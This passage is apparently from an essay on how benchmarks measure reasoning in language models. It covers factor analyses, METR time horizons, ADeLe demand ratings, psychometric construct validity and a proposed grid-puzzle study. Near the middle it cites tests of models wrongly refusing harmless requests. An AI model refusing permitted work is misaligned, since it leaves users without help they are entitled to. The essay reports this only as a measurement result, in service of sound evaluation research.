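The index also misses real differences between models. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than it predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests interpreting images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In a separate analysis of nearly the same data, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a second dimension that combines strong coding with weak vision and math, and named it "Claudiness".

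This second dimension doesn't look like reasoning, since math and coding lie in opposite directions along it. A year earlier, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) also found a second dimension, but math and coding went together on that one, and the paper called it "reasoning capability". Because the second dimension's meaning changes with the models and benchmarks, it is poor evidence for a distinct ability.

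### What lies beyond the first common factor

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain why scores rise and fall together. In tests of people, a single general factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. The figure for language models is usually higher. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

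Some studies have found a separate reasoning factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three factors among early models: comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. But the reasoning factor correlated at 0.51 with comprehension, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), and the analysis covered only 29 models. The number of factors also depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep. According to Zhu, another study used a more lenient rule and found eight factors.

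*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) makes the most direct claim that reasoning is separating from general capability. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation and the second for 7%. The second component separated competition math and hard science questions from school math and short programming problems. Krakauer interprets this as a split between reasoning and execution. But school math problems also require reasoning, and a simpler interpretation is that the component separates hard tests from easy ones.

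Krakauer then split the models by release date, using four of the benchmarks. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when reasoning models arrived. But the later group had only four models, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variation even if the four tests were unrelated. Saturation could also explain the drop. Once most models score close to 100% on a test, the remaining differences are largely noise and no longer match the differences on harder tests.

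Zhu tested whether the common factor only reflected models improving over time. Using 96 model configurations (some were the same model with different reasoning settings), Zhu predicted each benchmark score from the model's release date and analyzed what was left over. The common factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was uncertain enough that the share may not have changed. A standard test still supported keeping only one factor, so improvement over time doesn't fully explain the common factor.

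Factors beyond the first still added some information. Zhu hid each of the four benchmarks of paid work and tool use in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. A plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81%. The gain held up under resampling but reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Zhu was looking for a distinct ability to do paid work, but a reasoning benchmark could likewise add a little information without standing out as a separate factor.

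### Time horizons without the time

METR's measure has a similar problem. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model gives each AI system an ability score, then converts that score into human time. They plotted the unconverted scores, shifting and stretching the scale to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The scores were almost identical to METR's horizons, with an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match. They were visibly closer to METR's figures than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected time horizons were.

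This happens because a system's ability score depends on its results on all 228 tasks, so the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes hardly affects it. A system with a METR horizon of ten minutes is probably ranked correctly against weaker and stronger systems, but ten minutes may not be the length of task it can complete half the time.

Nguyen and Fithian conclude that, if the relationship is bent, METR's estimate should not be called a time horizon, although it may still be a good measure of ability. Outside the flat stretch, a time horizon and a measure of ability are nearly the same thing. The human times set the units and also help the model estimate how difficult each task is. But systems differ on METR's chart mostly in how many of these tasks they can do, whatever mix of abilities that takes.

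### Rating what each question demands

Factor analysis infers abilities from the scores of a group of models, so the abilities it finds can change when the group does. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 demands, using a method called ADeLe. Three of the demands are kinds of reasoning: logical, quantitative, and learning new concepts from examples. Others include attention, understanding what other people think, and five areas of knowledge.

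For example, suppose every A is a B, some Bs are Cs, no C is a D, and every D is an E. Working out that nothing follows about A and E might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. One in 1,000 seems far too few for this question, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not yet calibrated the scales properly.

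ADeLe also rates time separately from reasoning. One of its 18 demands, volume, rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to complete the task, according to the study's 2025 preprint. Putting ten simple additions into one question raises its volume but not its demand for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure a model's logical reasoning, they kept only questions on which no other demand was rated higher than logical reasoning, and defined the model's ability as the level at which it would answer half the questions correctly. Unlike a benchmark average, this level doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and got 62% of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its average to below 40% but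 leave its ability at 4.3.

These profiles can explain why models do well on some reasoning tests and badly on others. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning:

| Benchmark | Score | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Little reasoning |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | More reasoning |
| GPQA | 59.1% | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more science |
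| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Reasoning at level 4 or 5 |

The reasoning in GPQA was easier than in OlymMATH Easy, but the model did slightly worse on GPQA because it lacked the knowledge. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) sums up the finding as "AI can reason – but only to a point".

The profiles also provide the best evidence in these studies that reasoning and knowledge can vary separately. Knowledge scores depended mostly on a model's size, but models with reasoning training did better at logical and quantitative reasoning even when they were small. However, they also did better at picking out relevant information and understanding other people's thoughts, so the training seems to improve several abilities together.

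### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues tested whether the ratings could predict which questions a model would get right. They trained a separate predictor for each model, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how easy the answer was to guess. They measured accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

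| Questions | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same tasks as in training | 0.84 |
| New tasks | 0.81 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 |

A language model trained to make the same predictions from each question's text did about as well on familiar tasks. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and it fell further behind on new benchmarks.

Good predictions do not by themselves show that the reasoning ratings measure reasoning. The predictor also uses volume, guessability and how unusual a question is, and the researchers say these account for an important share of its accuracy. Volume is also strongly correlated with most of the other demands, so questions that take longer tend to be more demanding in other ways, even though each demand is rated separately.

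### What the benchmarks turned out to test

The ratings also show whether a benchmark tests what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues counted a benchmark as sensitive to a demand if its questions' ratings for that demand averaged at least 2, with a standard deviation of at least 1. They also wanted low ratings on everything the benchmark wasn't supposed to test. No benchmark met both standards.

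| Benchmark | Intended to test | Sensitive to |
|---|---|---|
| Civil Service Examination | Logical reasoning | Applied and social science knowledge |
| TempReason | Reasoning about the timing of events | Everyday knowledge |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning | Applied science knowledge |
| MedCalcBench | Medical calculation | Finding details in a text |
| OmniMath | Olympiad-level math reasoning | Logical reasoning and abstraction, but also finding details and picking out relevant information |

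The sensitivity standard is somewhat harsh. A benchmark made up entirely of level-4 logic problems would fail it, because the problems would not vary in difficulty. But the table shows why a total score across "reasoning" benchmarks may mostly measure something other than reasoning.

### Too few models and an AI rater

Factor analysis needs many systems with different strengths and weaknesses, and AI developers don't produce them. Krakauer notes that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that companies train for known benchmarks. If every company improves reasoning and knowledge together, scores for both will rise together even if the abilities are separate. Nobody can tell from a leaderboard whether the common factor reflects a single underlying ability or similar methods of building models.

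ADeLe avoids part of this problem because it measures each model without reference to the others. But its 15 models came from only three companies, and the newest were released around the end of 2024. The strongest models answered many level-5 questions correctly, so their ability estimates above 5 are extrapolations. Measuring today's models would require harder questions.

GPT-4o produced the ratings. Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 50 questions for each demand, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with theirs, scoring 0.86 on an index where 0.7 counts as good. But the authors sometimes lacked the expertise to judge the hardest questions.

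GPT-4o rated the questions, but it was also one of the models tested and helped grade the answers. If its ratings partly reflect which questions are hard for that model, they will predict its failures for the wrong reason. It was the most predictable of the 15 models. Ratings from another model, DeepSeek-V3, predicted results about as well, which is reassuring, although two models trained on similar text may misjudge the same questions.

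None of the 18 scales corresponds to breadth or depth. The logical reasoning scale covers applying any rules or procedures to reach a conclusion, so a level 4 question might require considering many linked things at once, following a long chain of steps, or neither. Zhou and colleagues considered setting the levels by adding components to a reasoning process, which would have come closer to measuring breadth or depth, but decided the resulting scales would be too specific and impossible to compare with one another.

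## What tests should a measure of reasoning pass?

Scores on a measure of reasoning should fall when tasks demand more reasoning and stay about the same when only the wording or the token limit changes. In the 1950s, psychologists developed methods for checking whether tests of people behave this way. Most of their methods also work for AI systems, but few benchmark designers use them.

### What construct validity means

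An employer can check a typing test against how fast people type at work. Reasoning has no comparable standard to check against, because nobody can observe it except through performance on tasks. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such an attribute a construct. Construct validity is how well the evidence supports treating a test's scores as a measure of the construct.

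The main idea of "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is that a construct implies many predictions, and a good test should fit all of them. Suppose someone claims that a test measures proneness to anxiety, and its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat after bad exam news. The test could instead measure academic ambition. But if its scores also match friends' ratings of how tense the students are, and are unrelated to their career aims, anxiety becomes the better explanation.

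Validity is also a matter of degree. Cronbach and Meehl imagined a test of creativity, which they defined as independent of knowledge. If its scores correlate at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, at least 16% of their variation (0.40²) does not reflect creativity. If they also correlate at 0.60 with creative problem-solving in a laboratory, at least 36% (0.60²) probably does. Creativity then accounts for between 36% and 84% of the variation.

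Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), stressed that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. A benchmark of school math problems may measure school math well but reasoning poorly. According to Messick, an interpretation can go wrong because the test leaves out important parts of the ability, or because its scores also depend on something irrelevant, as when hard wording in a history test penalizes poor readers. A test can have both faults.

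AI researchers have started to apply these standards. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, with 29 experts reading the papers. About 18.5% of the benchmarks tested reasoning.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence that it measures this | 53% |
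| Compared it with similar benchmarks | 35% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Reported uncertainty or statistical tests | 16% |

Nearly half of the definitions covered contested ideas. These percentages are approximate because pairs of reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

### Does difficulty rise with the feature that should cause it?

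If a test measures breadth, puzzles that require considering more linked things together should be harder, even when nothing else changes. An evaluator can generate puzzles at breadths of two, three and four, keep the number of items, words and steps the same, and check that accuracy falls with each increase in breadth. REL tried this, although its all-or-nothing scoring could account for part of the decline.

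Messick credits the psychologist Susan Embretson with the idea behind this test. In 1983 she proposed breaking a task into the mental processes it requires and building a theory of what makes it hard. A good theory lets researchers write questions of a chosen difficulty. Embretson's *Measuring Human Intelligence with Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that creates new questions while a person is being tested. This works only if the designers know how each feature of a question affects its difficulty.

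Mistakes also help show whether a test measures what it is meant to. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that if students often misread the questions on a math test, a low score doesn't reliably show weak math ability. They cited a study showing that a US Navy aptitude test combined two abilities, picturing things in space and mathematical reasoning. Evaluators can likewise sort a model's wrong answers by cause. If a model fails a broad puzzle because it miscopied a clue, the failure doesn't show that the puzzle was too broad for it.

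### Does the measure agree with the right tests?

Two tests of the same ability should agree, which psychologists call convergent validity. They should agree less with tests of other abilities, which is discriminant validity. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added that two tests may also agree because they share a format. To separate the effect of format from that of ability, researchers need to test at least two abilities, each in at least two formats.

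Suppose evaluators test breadth and depth with grid puzzles and again with short stories, and give all four tests to 60 models. All the correlations in this table are invented:

| Pair of tests | What they share | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth grids, breadth stories | Ability | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Depth grids, depth stories | Ability | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Breadth grids, depth grids | Format | 0.55 | 0.80 |
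| Breadth stories, depth stories | Format | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Breadth grids, depth stories | Neither | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Depth grids, breadth stories | Neither | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Ideally, tests of the same ability agree most, even though their formats differ. If models' scores on the breadth grids correlate more strongly with their scores on the depth grids than with their scores on the breadth stories, the tests mostly measure how well models handle grids or stories. Campbell and Fiske thought strong format effects were typical of psychological tests at the time.

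A test can also fail because it correlates too strongly with tests of something else. Campbell and Fiske's classic example is a test of social intelligence that the psychologist R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated at only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was no sign that social intelligence was a separate ability.

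AI benchmarks have this problem because models tend to do well or badly on all of them together. One remedy is to remove the part of each score that general capability predicts and correlate what is left, which statisticians call a partial correlation. To continue with invented numbers, suppose two breadth tests correlate at 0.90 with each other, a breadth test and a knowledge test correlate at 0.80, and every test correlates at 0.85 with a general capability index. The partial correlation between the two breadth tests is

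(0.90 − 0.85 × 0.85) / (1 − 0.85²) = 0.64

The same calculation for the breadth test and the knowledge test gives 0.28. The original correlations were almost the same, but the breadth tests correlate much more strongly with each other after controlling for general capability.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, made this kind of comparison on real benchmarks, but without removing the effect of general capability. They tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that produced usable rankings. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed about as well with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as they did with one another.

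They also predicted models' answers to individual questions, giving each model either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. Separate scores improved AUROC by 0.016 for pairs of reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. So two reasoning benchmarks had no more in common than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark.

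The method can detect a difference when there is one. Desai and colleagues paired tests of whether models refuse harmful requests with tests of whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones, and modeling separate abilities improved predictions by 0.062.

Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge were especially similar to one another. But the formats weren't spread evenly across the subjects, so the analysis can't fully separate the effects of format and subject.

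These results are good evidence that a benchmark's "reasoning" label means little, but weaker evidence that reasoning and knowledge are inseparable. On questions with a fixed right answer, Desai and colleagues told models to reply in a set form, such as only a number. This may have kept some models from working through problems in writing, where a difference in reasoning would be most likely to show.

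### Do scores survive changes that shouldn't matter?

A model that can reason through a problem should still solve it when the names in it change. An evaluator can test this by asking the same questions in two wordings and counting the answers that change. Suppose that, out of 200 questions, a model goes from right to wrong on 30 and from wrong to right on 12. Its score has dropped by 18 questions, or nine percentage points, with a standard error of about three, so the original wording was probably helping it.

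Bean and colleagues recommend building such variations into a benchmark, because language models are sensitive to small changes in a question. They also recommend choosing questions that represent the whole range of the ability being tested. For example, the AIME math competition uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, because contestants can't use calculators. A model's AIME score therefore may not show how it would do with larger numbers.

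Evaluators can use new questions to check whether a model has memorized answers. About 38% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which models may have seen in training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, probably because they had memorized some of the original answers. Evaluators can also keep some questions secret or generate new ones for each test.

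A prompt's instructions can affect model rankings as much as the questions do. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmarking project that included worked examples in its prompts. On ten benchmarks, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.74. On four others, where models wrote free answers that had to match the reference answer exactly, the average was 0.25, probably because the prompts led models to format their answers differently. These figures are rough because only three models appeared in both sets of rankings, but Desai and colleagues still dropped the four benchmarks from their main analysis.

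Evaluators should also vary token limits and access to tools. They can run every model with, say, 10,000, 50,000 and 250,000 tokens and see whether the ranking changes. If a model's accuracy keeps rising with the limit, they haven't found the most it can do, but if accuracy levels off, the limit isn't holding the model back. Tools can also change what a test measures, as when models wrote programs to print the Tower of Hanoi moves. Results with and without tools are both worth reporting, but they shouldn't be averaged together.

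### Do scores predict anything outside the test?

Cronbach and Meehl noted that coaching can raise a student's test score with or without improving schoolwork. The test still measures what it should only if the schoolwork improves too. AI developers coach their models constantly, so when a model's reasoning score jumps, evaluators can check whether the model also does better at work its developer didn't train it for.

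The easiest way to test a measure's predictions is to hold back part of the data. Nguyen and Fithian divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted their model on four and predicted the results for the fifth, repeating this until every group had been left out. Leaving out whole families is stricter than leaving out single tasks, because tasks in the same family resemble one another. But every family came from METR, so the check shows only that the model works for new tasks of the same sort.

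A stronger test would use real work, checking whether models' breadth on puzzles helps predict which bugs they can fix or which contracts they can review, beyond what a general capability index already predicts. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review used complete real-world tasks, so there are few existing benchmarks to draw on. There are also few models to test, and with 20, a correlation has to reach about 0.44 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

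### Five questions for a scale

METR's method labels each task with its human time, but it would also work with other labels. A breadth horizon, for example, would be the breadth at which a system solves half the puzzles. Nguyen and Fithian propose five questions for any scale of this type:

1. Are the tasks representative of the real tasks that matter?
2. Do one number for a system's ability and one for a task's difficulty describe the results well, or would more numbers do much better?
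3. Does the label mean the same objective thing for every task, does it capture what the evaluator cares about, and has someone measured it accurately?
4. Does the label predict which tasks AI systems find difficult?
5. Does a given difference in the label mean the same thing all along the scale? If not, can the evaluator correct for it?

Nguyen and Fithian assumed the answers to the first three questions were yes for METR's tasks and tested the other two. Human time did well on the fourth overall, but the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is evidence against it on the fifth.

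A breadth horizon would have trouble with the third question, because researchers count breadth in different ways, as the letter puzzle showed. It would also have trouble with the fifth, because levels of breadth may not be evenly spaced.

### How much better is a better score?

The fifth question is part of a wider problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that measures of AI capability can rank systems but can't show how much better one is than another. If one student gets six out of ten math questions right and another gets four, the first is probably better at math, but not 50% better.

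To compare the sizes of improvements, evaluators need an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, on which each extra unit always means the same amount. To say that one system is twice as capable as another, they also need a true zero, as the Kelvin scale has.

Lewis points out that the apparently equal units of item response theory come from its formula. The usual S-shaped curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% as two. A different curve would give different units, and the data give little basis for choosing between the curves. When Epoch AI replaced the S-shaped curve in its capability index with a nearly straight line, the fit was almost the same (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

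Time horizons have a true zero and a familiar unit. But if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the gain from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress, since the horizon rose from 293 minutes to 719. Lewis finds this absurd and suggests that the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder for them, so steady improvement in ability would appear as exponential growth in the time horizon. On METR's tasks, each extra six percentage points in a model's overall score corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon.

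Lewis also questions whether the 2024 acceleration in both time horizons and Epoch AI's index reflects faster progress. Around then, models were finishing METR's one-step tasks and moving on to its longer ones, and evaluators were adding many benchmarks of math, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the newer tasks separate models more sharply, a constant rate of improvement would look like an acceleration in both measures. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would look the same.

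Readers who replied mostly accepted the argument but disagreed about how much it matters. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures already agrees with it. Another replied that temperature was not simple either, because a gas thermometer and one based on electrical conductivity can agree at two fixed points and differ everywhere else. Scientists made progress anyway by building models that predicted the outcomes they needed and checking them constantly.

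Cronbach and Meehl used the same example 71 years earlier. People first judged heat by touch, then found that a column of mercury gave more consistent results. For instance, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Later, a theory of moving molecules explained why. Lewis hopes AI might follow this path but doubts it will happen soon, because AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling to calibrate against.

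Lewis thinks economic measures are the least bad, because people care about money and jobs directly. But extrapolating a measure with well-defined units can still produce absurd forecasts. One reader noted that if recent trends continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

Lewis's objection affects claims about speed, such as "AI is improving exponentially", more than the main question about reasoning. To find out whether breadth makes a task harder at a fixed length, evaluators only need to compare success rates. They don't have to assume that the levels of breadth are evenly spaced.

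### A study that separates length, breadth and depth

One way to make that comparison is to vary all three properties independently, with three levels of each. This gives 27 combinations. With 40 generated puzzles per combination, each model gets 1,080 puzzles.

The Latin square task used to test people would suit this design. Each puzzle would have several four-by-four grids, and the solver would have to find the shape that belongs in each grid's marked cell.

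- **Length** is the number of grids: 8, 16 or 32.
- **Breadth** is what the solver must combine to fill the marked cell: one row or column, a row with a column, or several of each. All grids are the same size and have the same number of filled cells.
- **Depth** is the number of grids in a chain: 2, 4 or 8. In a chain, each grid after the first is missing a clue that is the answer to the grid before it.

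A 16-grid puzzle, for example, could have eight chains of two grids, four chains of four, or two chains of eight. The total work would stay about the same, and only the dependence between grids would change. The first grid in each chain would take its missing clue from a list at the top of the page, so that every grid requires a lookup.

A computer can generate new puzzles for every test and check that no marked cell has a unique answer without the missing clue. Models would take the test without tools, since a short program could solve every grid.

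The analysis could use a regression in the same form as METR's curve:

logit p = a − b₁L − b₂B − b₃D

Here p is the chance of getting every grid in a puzzle right, and L, B and D are the levels of length, breadth and depth, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Each b measures how much one more level lowers the odds of success when the other two properties stay the same. If b₂ is 0.4, one more level of breadth lowers a 50% success rate to 40%. A second version would estimate each level separately instead of assuming the steps are equal.

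The three explanations for failure on long tasks make different predictions:

| Explanation | More grids | Longer chains, same number of grids | Broader grids, same number of grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slips at a constant rate | Success falls | No change | No change |
| Random slips, plus trouble with depth | Success falls | Success falls | No change |
| Random slips, plus trouble with breadth | Success falls | No change | Success falls |

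If a model gets each grid right 96% of the time and its errors are random, it should solve 72% of 8-grid puzzles, 52% of 16-grid puzzles and 27% of 32-grid puzzles, whether the chains are short or long.

Success could fall as grids get broader for two reasons. Broader grids might make slips slightly more common, and these add up over a puzzle. If accuracy per grid fell from 96% to 90%, success on 16-grid puzzles would fall from 52% to 19%. Or the model might be unable to combine that many things, in which case its accuracy on each broad grid would be close to the 25% expected from guessing. To tell these apart, evaluators should record the answer to every grid as well as whether the whole puzzle was right. They should also score each answer against what would be correct given the model's earlier mistakes, so that one early slip isn't counted as several.

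The study could also test the time horizon directly. Evaluators would time people on puzzles from all 27 cells and add the logarithm of human time to the regression. If breadth and depth then made no difference, human time would already account for their effects, at least for these puzzles. If they still mattered, puzzles that take people equally long would differ in difficulty for AI depending on their breadth and depth.

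With a success rate near 50%, the standard error for one cell is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40), or about eight percentage points, which is too large for comparing single cells. But each level of each property appears in nine cells, or 360 puzzles, which reduces the standard error to about 2.6 points. The difference between two levels has a standard error of 3.7 points, so the study would probably detect a ten-point effect. It would be much worse at detecting whether breadth matters more in deep puzzles than in shallow ones, because that comparison involves four groups of 120 puzzles and has a standard error of about nine points.

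These figures apply only if the puzzles are neither too easy nor too hard. The strongest models of late 2026 might solve nearly all of them, so evaluators would need a trial run to find suitable numbers of grids.

Models could also get around the design. A model that writes out its reasoning can split a broad grid into narrow steps, so evaluators should count its tokens and repeat the test with written reasoning turned off where possible. A model could also shorten a chain by solving each grid for all four shapes it might receive from the previous grid, then matching up the results. This takes more work but removes much of the depth.

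Even if the results are clear, the puzzles leave out much of what makes real work hard. The solver knows exactly what to find and where each clue comes from, whereas someone debugging a program has to work out which facts matter and what steps to take. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so they would not show whether a model can treat familiar patterns as single units, as experts do. They also give no feedback, so a model would get little credit for being good at noticing and fixing its mistakes. To find out how much these omissions matter, evaluators could rate a set of real software bugs for breadth and depth and check whether models that struggle with broad grids also struggle with bugs that involve many interacting parts.
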